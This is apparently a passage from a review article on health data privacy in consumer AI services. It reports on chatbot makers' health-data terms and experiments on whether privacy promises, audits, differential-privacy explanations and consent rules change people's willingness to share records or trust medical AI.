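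Geoghegan's further claim that ChatGPT is bound only by its own promises goes a little too far, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and Washington State and Nevada have passed laws on consumer health data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* acknowledges that those two laws may cover some of what users provide. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lists what it counts as consumer health data, including a location that could reveal an attempt to seek care and any other information from which someone could infer a person's health. A pregnancy inferred from shopping would fit that description, though HIPAA wouldn't cover it.

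### What the chatbot companies promise

OpenAI opened a health service to a limited group in January 2026. At the time, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that the company did not call it HIPAA compliant and excluded health conversations from model training by default. On 23 July, OpenAI launched the service more widely for US users, who can link medical records and Apple Health data to their accounts. OpenAI's earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so European law has had little bearing on the record-linking service so far.

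In July, OpenAI said in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". Under the privacy notice dated 19 November, OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves, but conversations that refer to them, and content derived from them, "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". A cholesterol result synced from a hospital therefore stays out of training. But if the user asks what the result means for someone whose father died of a heart attack at 50, that conversation may be used for training unless the user has turned model improvement off.

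In under four months, a protection that had applied to everyone came to depend on a setting. This bears out Geoghegan's warning in January that "ChatGPT can change the terms of its service at any time". Users still have a choice, and the change is not evidence that anyone has misused their data.

Two competitors make broader promises. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* says the company doesn't use anything people share with its health service to train AI models or for advertising. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on health data that Claude accesses through its connections to lab results and health apps, according to Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight*.

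On the harm account, users should care at least as much about disclosure to particular people as about training and advertising, and OpenAI's terms restrict such disclosure less. The company says it doesn't sell personal data, but it may disclose it to meet a legal obligation or as part of a business transaction. A promise not to train on a psychiatric history doesn't protect a user if a court orders the company to hand over their conversations. Few users will know about these terms. Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, told Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, that very few consumers read the policies and that they may want to think twice about sharing their records.

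### Stigma and permanence in a German experiment

Whether people hesitate to share health data seems to depend on the diagnosis. Germany's electronic health record lets patients decide which documents go in and who may see them. For *Privacy Fact Sheets for Mitigating Disease-Related Privacy Concerns*, Von Kalckreuth and Feufel built a clickable mock-up of a real insurer's app. They recruited 471 people in Germany through an online platform in spring 2024 and analysed the choices of 393, after excluding incomplete and invalid responses. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four medical reports and imagined having received it. Two reports concerned conditions with little stigma, a broken wrist (acute) and rheumatoid arthritis (chronic), and two concerned more stigmatised ones, gonorrhoea (acute) and HIV (chronic). Participants then chose whether to upload the report. Just before choosing,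 some of them, selected at random, saw a privacy fact sheet that briefly explained how they could control their data.

Overall, 92% uploaded a report with little stigma and 76% uploaded a stigmatized one. The counts below are the whole numbers that best fit the published totals and odds ratios:

| Report | Uploads without fact sheet | Uploads with fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea or HIV | 64 of 101 (63%) | 97 of 110 (88%) |
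| Broken wrist or arthritis | 90 of 97 (93%) | 77 of 85 (91%) |

The fact sheet brought uploads of stigmatized reports almost level with the rest, and made no clear difference to uploads of the other reports. Von Kalckreuth and Feufel report this contrast as an odds ratio of 5.95, which compares the sheet's effects on the two groups of reports. Odds here are uploads divided by refusals. With the sheet, the odds for gonorrhoea and HIV rose from 64:37 to 97:13, about 4.3 times as high, while the odds for the other two conditions fell slightly, to about 0.75 times their original level. Dividing 4.3 by 0.75 gives about 5.8, close to the published 5.95, which comes from a model that also accounts for whether the disease was chronic. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the sheet made people six times as likely to upload a stigmatized report. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.66 to 21.74,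 so the direction of the contrast is much more certain than its size.

Whether a disease was chronic or acute had less influence than whether it was stigmatized. Participants rated uploading a chronic diagnosis as somewhat riskier than uploading an acute one (4.82 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale), but they uploaded both about equally often. The gap in perceived risk between stigmatized and other conditions was more than twice as large (5.15 against 3.88). The fact sheet did not clearly work better for either acute or chronic disease, although the interval for that comparison is wide enough to include a threefold difference in either direction. In an earlier study by the same group, where participants judged acute and chronic reports side by side, the course of the disease did affect uploads. People may notice permanence mainly when they can compare acute and chronic diseases directly.

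Because participants were randomly assigned to what they saw, the experiment is good evidence that stigma and the fact sheet changed their choices, but it is weak evidence about how many patients would upload a real report. Participants were not deciding about their own diagnoses, and the researchers excluded anyone who had ever had one of the four conditions, although people living with a stigmatized disease tend to be more careful about revealing it. The participants were 32 years old on average, and within the sample each extra year of age was associated with about 3.5% lower odds of uploading. Both stigmatized conditions were sexually transmitted infections, so the result may not apply to a psychiatric note. Since 93% were already willing to upload the ordinary reports, the fact sheet could do little to increase uploads of those reports.

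### Mental and physical health on ChatGPT

Kelly and colleagues studied something closer to psychiatric information. Between August 2023 and March 2024, they asked 216 Australians who had used ChatGPT to imagine four situations, in random order. Two involved physical health and two mental health, and in only one of each pair did the message to ChatGPT contain identifying details such as a name and age. Participants rated how likely they would be to upload the information, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

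Average willingness was 3.20 for physical health and 2.84 for mental health. Identifying details (name and age) made a bigger difference, lowering the average from 3.45 to 2.59. All four averages were below the middle of the scale. Participants had just read that ChatGPT stores what users type to train future versions, which may have made some of them less willing.

Stigma is a plausible reason for the gap between mental and physical health, but the study doesn't establish it, because the questions differed in more than sensitivity. One asked about uploading a physical health report to find options for recovery, while the other asked about uploading mental health information to understand what the person was experiencing. Participants might expect ChatGPT to be better at the first task. They may also have had someone they would rather talk to. For the mental health situations, 61% said they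 would turn to a family doctor or to a friend, partner or relative, compared with 53% for the physical ones.

Earlier research cited by Kelly and colleagues suggests the opposite. People preferred a chatbot for embarrassing subjects such as sexually transmitted infections, because a machine would not judge them. The two results are compatible if stigma makes people wary of whoever might think less of them. The same diagnosis could then lead a patient who fears a doctor's disapproval to prefer an AI system and a patient who fears a leak to avoid one, so a survey that measures only how sensitive the information is can't predict which will happen.

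The sample was mostly young women, many of them first-year psychology students, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone was ill. The answers were also collected before ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations or linked to medical records. They give a fair idea of which details made these users hesitate, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how many people would hesitate now.

### Data type and recipient together

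In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied both the type of data and its recipient to find out whether the recipient changes how people see a given type of data. For three days, 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked at home to an AI assistant about their mood, memory, exercise and past. They then rated their comfort with the use of seven types of data, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). They rated each type three times: for use by the assistant to personalize its support, for sharing with clinicians, and for sharing with care partners such as relatives or home aides.

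Comfort averaged 5.50 with the assistant as the recipient, 5.28 with clinicians and 5.05 with care partners. It varied more by type of data, from 5.89 for demographic information to 4.59 for the life stories people told during the reminiscence sessions. Voice recordings were also near the bottom, at 4.90. The effect of the recipient differed by type of data. Data type explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, and the recipient and the combination of the two explained about 1% each. These effects are modest, and most participants were fairly comfortable with most of the uses.

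Data can be sensitive without being medical. Participants were less comfortable sharing their life stories than their demographic details, even though a story such as a memory of a first marriage may contain nothing about health. The Viranda team suggests separate, revisable permissions for each kind of use, so that someone could let the assistant use their sleep data but keep it out of summaries sent to a daughter.

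Viranda and colleagues warn against concluding that older people trust AI more than their doctors or families, and the study's design gives good reasons for the warning. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, when they knew it better. The assistant would also be working mostly with information it already had, while the clinicians and relatives would be learning something new. Participants had real conversations with the assistant, but the data transfers they rated were only described on cards. They were also comfortable with technology, and nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before. The researchers had assured them that only the research team could see their data. With a commercial assistant, the manufacturer would also receive the data, and the researchers didn't ask about that on any card.

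## Whether privacy promises make people more willing to share health data

The maker of a home assistant can promise to limit what it does with a recorded life story, though it can't make the story less personal. Companies, hospitals and researchers make many such promises when they ask for health data. Patients can't see whether an organization later deletes or anonymizes their data as promised, so they have to decide whether to believe it. By contrast, the fact sheet in the German upload experiment explained controls that patients could operate themselves.

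### Donating a medical record

Wang, De Viti and colleagues, in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2026), tested four privacy promises in a vignette experiment with 494 US adults. Participants imagined being asked to donate their medical record to an organization developing a treatment for a chronic disease, such as diabetes or heart failure. The record included their illnesses, test results, medicines and habits. The vignette randomly described the organization as for-profit or non-profit.

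Most participants then read one promise:

- **Anonymization:** software removes identifying details when it collects the record.
- **Access control:** only the scientists working on the treatment can read the record.
- **Expiration:** the record is deleted or locked after a time that the donor chooses.
- **Purpose restriction:** the organization can use the record only for this treatment.

Some participants also read that someone would audit the technology. Forty people read no promise. Everyone rated how likely they were to donate and how likely they thought various outcomes were, such as any employee being able to open the record.

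The table covers people who read no promise, or one promise without an audit. Each group had only 17 to 21 people. In the middle columns, the first figure is the share of people who expected the protection without reading any promise, and the second is the share who expected it after reading the promise.

| Promise | Expected it of a for-profit | Expected it of a non-profit | Would donate to a for-profit | Would donate to a non-profit |
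|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58% | 71% |
| Anonymization | 26% → 68% | 52% → 67% | 58% | 78% |
| Access control | 37% → 58% | 43% → 42% | 68% | 68% |
| Expiration | 37% → 67% | 57% → 100% | 67% | 82% |
| Purpose restriction | 37% → 74% | 76% → 84% | 53% | 89% |

Promises raised people's expectations of for-profit organizations. The increase was statistically significant for every promise except access control, and on two of the four protections it brought expectations close to or above those for non-profits. For non-profits, only the promise of expiration made a significant difference.

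Willingness to donate changed much less. If we include the people who also read about an audit, 64% of the 230 people given a privacy promise from a for-profit would donate, compared with 58% of the 19 given no promise. For non-profits, the figures are 73% of 224 and 71% of 21.

Some figures in the paper's introduction don match its detailed results. The introduction says 89% were willing to donate to a non-profit with no promise, but in the detailed results that figure is for the group who read about purpose restriction. The introduction also says that promises raised expectations of for-profits from 50%, while the detailed results show starting points of 26% to 37%. The first discrepancy affects Wang and colleagues' argument that promises did little for non-profits because people already expected so much of them. If 89% were willing from the start, a promise could add little. At 71%, the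 no-promise figure in the detailed results, there was still room for a promise to help, and it's less obvious why it didn't.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit from the privacy promise. With only 19 people in the for-profit group without a promise, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 17 percentage points in willingness to share to a rise of about 29.

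The researchers' statistical model doesn't settle the matter either. It showed no direct link between reading a promise and being willing to donate, but it held people's expectations constant. That excludes any effect a promise has by changing expectations, which is the main way it could work.

Wang and colleagues infer that promises raise expectations, which make people more willing to donate. They tested the first step by random assignment. The second rests on a correlation: people who expected the organization to keep to its stated purpose had 3.25 times the odds of donating if it was for-profit, and 5.21 times if it was non-profit. Someone who thinks well of medical research may both expect good conduct and want to contribute, whatever the organization promises. The results for the for-profit group that read the purpose promise also fit the inference poorly. Expectations in that group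 were twice as high as without a promise, yet 10 of its 19 members would donate, compared with 11 of the 19 people who had read no promise.

### What people assume about non-profits

People who had read no promise expected more of non-profits on all four protections. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of an organization's mission carries over to practices people know nothing about. One participant, who had read nothing about privacy, trusted that the non-profit would "uphold strict privacy and ethical standards". The effect may partly reflect trust in universities, though, because a sample screen in the paper's earlier version, Wang and Dubey's *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2024), gives a university and a research institute as examples of a non-profit. People might expect less of a non-profit hospital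 chain or a patients' charity.

Being a non-profit guarantees none of these protections. Wang and colleagues note that many health organizations ask for broad consent, which permits uses beyond the original study. They also cite a non-profit mental health helpline that shared its data with a commercial company, to public outcry. Some people had assumed the helpline would never do this, but it had not promised that.

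Much of the reluctance to give data to companies also had little to do with privacy. When participants explained their decisions, about half of the reasons concerned helping research, a relative's illness or a reward for the donor. In the for-profit version, 11.4% refused because they disliked such organizations. Some objected to giving away data that the company would profit from, and one wrote that the company could "BUY it from me for a reasonable amount". Deleting the record after five years would not address that objection.

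The four promises did not include consent, since donating a record already involves agreeing to give it. Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues did include it in a choice experiment, using 2020 data on 3,539 US adults, in which each description of data sharing combined several protections. Participants valued consent more than deletion, oversight or transparency. This fits the heart patients' wish to choose for themselves who receives their data. But this ranking shows only which protections people value most, and they might refuse to share their data even with those in place.

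### Why audits added little

An audit should give people a reason to believe a privacy promise, which the promise alone does not. Wang and colleagues described two kinds. In an expert audit, an outside board appointed by the organization regularly checks the technology and publishes its findings. In what they call self-auditing, anyone can check the technology, including the donor or an expert the donor trusts.

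Neither a privacy promise alone nor one with an audit statement made people noticeably more willing to donate their health data. Among the 148 people who read only a promise, 70% were willing, compared with 67% of the 306 who also read an audit statement. The paper reports one exception. When a for-profit recipient promised to limit the purposes it used the data for, 28 of the 39 people who read an audit statement would donate, compared with 10 of the 19 who did not. However, this is one of eight combinations of promise and recipient, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance in groups so small.

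People noticed the audits, but expecting one did not make them more confident that the organization would keep the promise. Among those who read about an expert audit, 82% expected one to take place, compared with 62% of those who did not read about one. People in the pilot study worried that auditors and organizations might collude, so the researchers added the second kind of audit. One interviewee objected that just because "somebody else says something doesn't mean that it's real".

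Other participants thought that audits did not address the real danger. One wrote that even if an organization checked its technology, information taken in a breach would still be stolen. This objection is reasonable, because an audit can show that deletion software deletes records but not that nobody copied them first. Participants also read only that an audit would happen. A published report describing a fault and its repair might persuade more people, but the experiment did not include one.

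### Explaining differential privacy to health app users

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change a published result, is harder to promise in a sentence. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested several descriptions of it on US workers from an online job platform. Participants imagined installing a health app that asked seven fairly ordinary questions, on topics such as height and exercise habits, and seven more sensitive ones, on topics such as family medical history, drug use and income. For each question, they chose whether the app could use their answer only on the phone, on both the phone and the company's server, or not at all.

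One group read about the central form of differential privacy, in which the company holds the true answers. Another read about the local form, in which the phone adds noise before sending the answers. A comparison group read only about the benefits of sharing. *Replication* (Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt, 2022) repeated the test in Germany with a sample recruited to match the population. Participants were told that shared answers would train machine learning algorithms to improve the app's recommendations. The table shows how often people allowed the server to use their answers.

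| | Ordinary questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| US, no explanation | 67% | 34% |
| US, central form | 63% | 45% |
| US, local form | 59% | 40% |
| Germany, no explanation | 48% | 26% |
| Germany, central form | 57% | 40% |
| Germany, local form | 58% | 39% |

Explanations increased sharing on the sensitive questions in both countries, by 11 or 6 points in the US and 14 or 13 points in Germany, depending on the explanation. On the ordinary questions, sharing rose in Germany and fell in the US, which is why the overall averages differ. Across all questions, sharing in Germany rose from 37% without an explanation to 49% or 48% with one. In the US it went from 50% to 54% or 50%, which was not a significant change.

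Kühtreiber and colleagues had expected Germans to be more cautious, and suggest that people had grown used to digital services by the summer of 2021, after the lockdowns. Their sample was also older and less educated than the American one. US participants may already have been so willing to share ordinary facts that an explanation could only remind them of risks. The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so none of these possibilities has direct support.

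Both results also share a weakness. The researchers dropped participants who failed a question about the description they had read, but the comparison groups had no description to be tested on. In Germany this removed 124 of the 330 people assigned to the central form. Those who remained had read more carefully and may have been more willing to share anyway. By a rough calculation, the central form's advantage over the comparison group would disappear if the 124 people removed would have shared 23% of the time. We don't know whether they would have, but the German increase is less certain than its size suggests.

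### Sharing without understanding

People who shared more after reading an explanation had not necessarily understood it. In their second experiment, Kühtreiber and colleagues gave each participant one of eleven descriptions and then tested their understanding. Only 13% called their description hard to understand. But when asked whether an attacker who broke into the company's database could see their data, 30% of those who had read about the central form correctly said yes, and 49% of those who had read about the local form correctly said no.

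The wording made some difference. Xiong and colleagues found that naming companies that used the technique affected people's choices. This effect is unpredictable, since one of the German participants refused to share because Google was involved and another agreed because Google and Apple used the method. Describing the consequences worked better than describing the mathematics. When Xiong and colleagues spelled out whether the protection depended on trusting the company and its server, people withheld their answers less often under the local form (10.9%) than under the central form (13.6%). The difference is in the right direction, because the local form protects people better, but it is small.

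Two other studies asked about medical records. In an experiment summarized by Kühtreiber and colleagues, Cummings and colleagues condensed 76 real descriptions of differential privacy into six short ones and asked people about sharing their salary or medical records. The descriptions raised people's expectations of privacy but not their willingness to share. Wang and colleagues later found much the same with simpler promises.

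Wen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explanation designs on user understanding differential privacy*, asked 228 people whether they would give their medical records to a non-profit for research, then explained local differential privacy and asked again. One group read a text explanation, while the other saw an illustration of a lottery in which five of the 20 balls stood for the person's real data and the other 15 for false data.

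The illustration taught people more than the text did about protection from the organization itself. The share who answered that question correctly rose from 11% to 62% in the illustration group and from 11% to 19% in the text group. But willingness to share clearly increased only in the text group, from 2.50 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. In the illustration group it rose from 2.66 to 2.82, which could be chance. About a fifth of the illustration group worried that their real data might be sent. They had understood the method correctly, since one draw in four sends the real data. Nobody in the text group mentioned this possibility.

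This result counts against the assumption that a better explanation will always bring in more data, but it doesn't prove that better understanding makes people less willing to share. Wen and colleagues did not show that the two increases differed reliably. They also had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so some of the increase may come from being asked again just after reading reassuring material.

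### When people learn how strong the protection is

All of these descriptions left out the privacy budget ε, which sets how strong the protection is. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) included it in *What Are the Chances?*, where they asked 963 US adults to imagine a one-question workplace survey about whether their manager supported them adequately. The participant wants to answer no, everyone else on the team will answer yes, and the manager may retaliate. To protect the responses, the company adds random noise to the number of noes before reporting it to the manager.

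The real number is 1 if the participant answers no, and 0 if the participant stays out. A manager who knows how the rest of the team voted will suspect the participant whenever the reported number is above one half. With the type of noise in this experiment, the chance that a participant who answers no comes under suspicion is

1 − ½e^(−ε/2).

The chance that a participant who stays out comes under suspicion is the remainder, ½e^(−ε/2). Nanayakkara and colleagues turned these chances into plain frequencies:

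| ε | Reports out of 100 that raise suspicion if the participant stays out | The same if the participant answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

At ε = 0.1, answering honestly hardly changes the risk. At ε = 4, it very nearly gives the participant away.

People were less willing to share their data when the privacy protection was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so going from 0.1 to 4 cut the odds by more than half. Participants who read the frequencies had about twice the odds of sharing of those who read that there was no protection, and more than twice the odds of those who read a standard description of differential privacy without ε. The standard description therefore did little or nothing to increase sharing compared with no protection.

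In one format, however, participants saw not frequencies but ten sample reports, five for each choice, with numbers that could be fractional or negative. They understood the risk less well than any other group that answered the test questions, including the group with no protection. They were also the most willing to share, with about three times the odds of that group. So people can respond sensibly to the strength of a protection and still be most willing to share when the explanation confuses them.

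### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Nanayakkara and colleagues compared strong protection with weak protection and told people what each would mean for them. The other researchers mostly compared a description with no description, or one description with another. People may care a lot about how likely their data is to be exposed and still ignore an announcement that a company uses a technique they have never heard of.

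The scenarios also differ in how clear the threat is. A manager who may retaliate is a known person with a motive, and over 75% of participants said they were concerned or very concerned. The danger from a health app's server or a research institute is much vaguer. This is a reason to doubt that the 0.81 would hold for medical records, where the patient rarely knows who might misuse them or how. The workplace scenario is also harder to interpret because some participants refused to lie and said they would answer honestly whatever the risk.

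The effect also depends on how sensitive the data are. Explanations increased sharing of sensitive answers in both the US and Germany, and the German fact sheet clearly increased uploads only for stigmatized diseases. This may be because people will share harmless data, such as their height, without reassurance. If so, averaging over many kinds of data will hide most of the effect, and a study that asks only for harmless data will find none.

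In all of these experiments, people said whether they would share their data but did not actually share any records. Wang and colleagues argue that stated willingness is best treated as an upper limit on actual sharing, because people tend to overstate it consistently. That would distort estimates of the donation rate more than comparisons between two groups that both overstate. But a privacy promise that participants read carefully in a survey may have less influence on a real consent screen, where many people will skip it.

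### Privacy washing

Privacy washing means advertising privacy protections to win more data or goodwill than the protections justify. Wang and colleagues consider for-profit companies the most likely to do this, because one sentence about anonymization raised the share of people who expected anonymization from 26% to 68%. Their example is GoodRx, which promised never to share personal health information and then shared it with advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission took action against the company in 2023.

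In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) showed that a privacy promise needs little substance to persuade people. In November 2021 they asked 1,457 people in the UK to imagine selling their driving data through an online marketplace. One group read that the marketplace would see all the data but give buyers only summary statistics. A second group read that it used multi-party computation, a form of encrypted computation. A third read a very similar description of "Data-Computation-Protection", a technology the researchers had made up.

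The real technology and the invented one both increased trust and willingness to share, with no significant difference between them. The participants' response is understandable, because both descriptions promised similar protection, and if the promise had been true, the name of the method would hardly have mattered. But they couldn't check the promise, and neither can most patients. Driving data are less intimate than medical records, so people might be more suspicious of an unknown method for protecting their health data, though it's hard to see how they would investigate it.

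People may not be easily taken in by privacy promises. Many participants in the medical record experiment doubted that any technology could prevent a breach, and one wrote that "no privacy technology is foolproof". In the for-profit version, 21.2% expressed such doubts. In Germany, some of those who refused to share cited the risk of a leak or hack. A promise also improved a company's image more clearly than it increased donations of records.

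The reply is right about breaches, but in the GoodRx case the company itself passed the data on. Only 8.6% of people in the for-profit version doubted that the organization had any motive to keep its promise. Someone who worries about hackers may still believe a false statement about advertisers. Not everyone recognizes the risk of breaches, either. Most of the Germans who read about the central form of differential privacy did not realize that a thief could take their true answers from the database. A company could exploit that mistake without lying, by advertising differential privacy and not saying which form it uses.

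## How much privacy counts when people judge an AI's decision

People may share their health records and still doubt what an AI concludes from them, so experiments on data sharing can't show whether better privacy makes people more likely to believe those conclusions. Vignette and choice experiments can test this if they vary how a system handles data, but few have done so, and much of the evidence people cite comes from studies that varied something else.

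### Sixteen choices between heart monitors

The most direct test used an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that check for atrial fibrillation. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), from the Mayo Clinic and Yale, recruited 340 US patients through a registry of research volunteers. They asked the patients to imagine that their own doctor or another health care provider had recommended the device. Participants saw 16 pairs of information labels and, for each pair, picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, while the company and the device's functions stayed the same.

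The table gives each effect in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Information on the label | What the labels compared | Chance of being trusted | Chance of being accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Absent or present | 19.3 (16.0 to 22.7) | 13.3 (10.0 to 16.6) |
| Accuracy | Low or high | 16.6 (14.4 to 18.9) | 14.9 (12.7 to 17.1) |
| Clinician oversight | Absent or present | 15.5 (12.6 to 18.4) | 17.9 (15.0 to 20.8) |
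| Added value over usual care | Absent or present | 14.1 (12.2 to 16.0) | 15.6 (13.3 to 17.9) |
| Data sharing | Opt-out or opt-in | 9.0 (6.9 to 11.1) | 10.9 (8.3 to 13.5) |
| Expert endorsement | Absent or present | 7.3 (4.9 to 9.7) | 9.0 (6.7 to 11.3) |
| Validation | Internal or external | 2.8 (0.9 to 4.6) | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.7) |
| Safety audits | Reactive or proactive | 0.1 (−2.3 to 2.4) | 0.7 (−1.8 to 3.3) |

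Opt-in data sharing clearly had less effect on trust than the top four items. The gap was much smaller for acceptance, where opt-in was only 2.4 points behind regulatory approval and the two intervals overlap. Patients seem to have given opt-in sharing more weight, relative to approval, when deciding what to use than when deciding what to trust.

### How to read an effect of nine points

Each figure in the table is an average marginal effect. To compute it, the researchers first fitted a model in which the probability of picking a device is

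P = 1 / (1 + exp(−V)),

where V adds up a weight for each item on the label and a starting value for each participant. They then predicted P for every label in the data twice, once as if it offered opt-out sharing and once as if it offered opt-in, and left everything else unchanged. The average marginal effect is the average difference between the two predictions.

The averaging matters because the same weight can change P by different amounts. Suppose opt-in adds 0.4 to V (an invented number). That raises one device's chance of being picked from 50% to about 60%, but another's from 90% to only about 93%. The average effect across the two devices is about 6.5 percentage points.

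Patients had to choose one device from each pair, so if half the labels offer opt-in, an effect of 9.0 points means that they chose opt-in devices about 54.5% of the time and opt-out devices about 45.5%. It doesn't mean that trust rose by 9%, or that nine patients in 100 changed their minds. Every patient might lean slightly towards opt-in, or a small group might insist on it while the rest ignore it. In the second case, a hospital that didn't offer opt-in would lose some patients altogether. Zhu and colleagues compared subgroups only for the four strongest items, so it isn't known whether the effect of the data rule varies as much as the effects of those items, where the differences could be large. For example, clinician oversight raised trust by 23.4 points among people aged 55 or over and by 10.3 points among those aged 35 to 54.

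### Two consent rules are not privacy and its absence

The labels tested privacy and regulatory approval in different ways, so we can't conclude from the table that patients care roughly half as much about privacy as about approval. For approval, participants chose between a device with official approval and one whose label didn't mention any, which some may have taken to mean that it had none. For privacy, both devices had a rule about data sharing, and the descriptions used the phrase "deidentified data". No label described a company that sells named heart records to advertisers.

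The result for safety shows how misleading the ranking can be. Trust was almost the same whether audits were proactive or reactive. Both are ways of looking after safety, so the result doesn't show that patients don't mind whether a heart monitor is safe.

Data sharing is more fairly compared with accuracy, validation and safety audits, which also appeared on every label in one of two versions. Of these four items, data sharing had the second-largest effect, behind accuracy. Changing the consent rule raised trust about as much as adding an endorsement from medical experts. The 9.0 points measure how much being asked before data is shared raised trust among people who may have assumed that the company would protect their data either way.

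Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for the modest effect. Participants may have found the wording reassuring, especially since their own provider had recommended the device, or they may have found consent rules too abstract to connect with their care. If patients felt reassured, removing the protection could badly damage trust, whereas a plainer description might increase the effect if they didn't grasp the rules. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives little support to the researchers' broader suggestion that privacy matters less to patients than to regulators.

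### The effect disappears with one label at a time

In a second experiment, the same patients each rated four labels, one at a time. In 71% of all ratings, patients agreed with the statement "I would trust the results from this AI device", although in 63% they agreed that they would seek a second opinion.

Here opt-in had no clear effect on trust in the results or on intention to use the device. Compared with opt-out, it multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.07 for trust (interval 0.83 to 1.37) and by 1.03 for intention to use (0.79 to 1.34). High accuracy multiplied the odds by 1.48 for trust and by 1.59 for intention to use.

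The result may have changed partly because people notice a consent rule mainly when they see the alternative next to it. A patient whose doctor recommends a single watch is in a situation closer to the second experiment than to the first. The questions also differed. Participants in the first experiment said which device they would trust more, and their answers could reflect the maker's conduct as well as the device's accuracy. Participants in the second said whether they would trust the device's results. The second question is a better test of whether data handling affects belief in the results, and the answers showed no clear effect, although the interval does not rule out a modest one.

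The statistical model may have understated any effect of opt-in on trust, because it controlled for how credible and useful participants found each label. If opt-in increased trust by making a label more credible, the model would have excluded that increase. This probably made little difference, since opt-in had no clear effect on credibility either. Opt-in did make people less likely to agree that the label gave them all the information they needed, perhaps because being offered a choice made them want to know more about what they would be choosing.

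The sample also limits how far both results generalize. More than three quarters of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly all had health insurance, and volunteers on a research registry may be unusually comfortable sharing health data.

### A study of 3,000 people that didn't vary privacy

A much larger experiment provides evidence on how privacy compares with accuracy and oversight. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Participants imagined visiting a clinic where a booth photographs their rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated their trust in both diagnoses.

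| Change in the visit | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in points |
|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Representative training data, rather than no information | 11.9 |
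| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The ratings of trust followed much the same pattern.

Privacy is missing from the table because the researchers didn't vary it. One of their six features was "data quality", but this concerned whether the people in the training data resembled the US population. None of the descriptions mentioned who would see the photograph, how long the clinic would keep it or whether a company could train a new model on it. Participants had no reason to assume that privacy differed between the two visits, so it couldn't affect which one they chose. The study therefore gives no estimate of how much privacy matters, and doesn't show that it matters less than the features in the table.

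The same problem affects the reasons people gave in their own words. About 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% mentioned the presence of a clinician, but privacy wasn't among the nine subjects that came up more than 100 times. People were explaining a choice between visits that didn't differ in privacy, so this doesn't show that they were indifferent to it.

In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, accuracy had the strongest influence partly because some of the visits offered an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Raising the AI to a general practitioner's standard produced the largest single gain, 19.1 points. Raising it further to a specialist's standard added only 5.7 points, about half as much as FDA approval.

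### In Singapore, a widespread fear and no way to express it

A Singapore study with the opposite choice of options produced a very different ranking. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 596 members of a health opinion panel between August and October 2023. Participants imagined a hospital stay and repeatedly chose one of three AI systems to help with their diagnosis and treatment.

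People gave 31.5% of the weight in these choices to who bears responsibility for the AI's suggestions, 27.7% to whether anyone could explain them, 15.9% to whether developers had tested the system for discrimination, and only about 9% to the quality of the suggestions. But even the worst system on offer was as good as a doctor, so the results show that people cared more about responsibility and explanation than about improvements beyond a doctor's standard. They don't show that people would accept a less accurate AI because a doctor took responsibility for it. The decision to offer only systems at least as good as a doctor may explain much of the difference between what Singaporeans and Americans seem to want.

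Toh and colleagues also left privacy out of their features, which they took from an earlier Danish survey that hadn't included it. Yet in a separate part of the questionnaire, 87% of participants were at least somewhat afraid that AI would bring more surveillance and collection of personal data. This was by far the most common fear; 58% feared unemployment and 51% feared that AI would unintentionally harm people.

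Privacy seems to matter little in the choice experiment, but the fears people reported might suggest that it dominated their thinking. The question about surveillance was about AI in general, and people didn't have to give anything up to answer it. A person could fear surveillance and still pick the hospital AI with the best explanations, whatever it did with the data. Only an experiment that includes data handling in the options could show whether the fear would change their choice.

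### How privacy ranks across 27 studies

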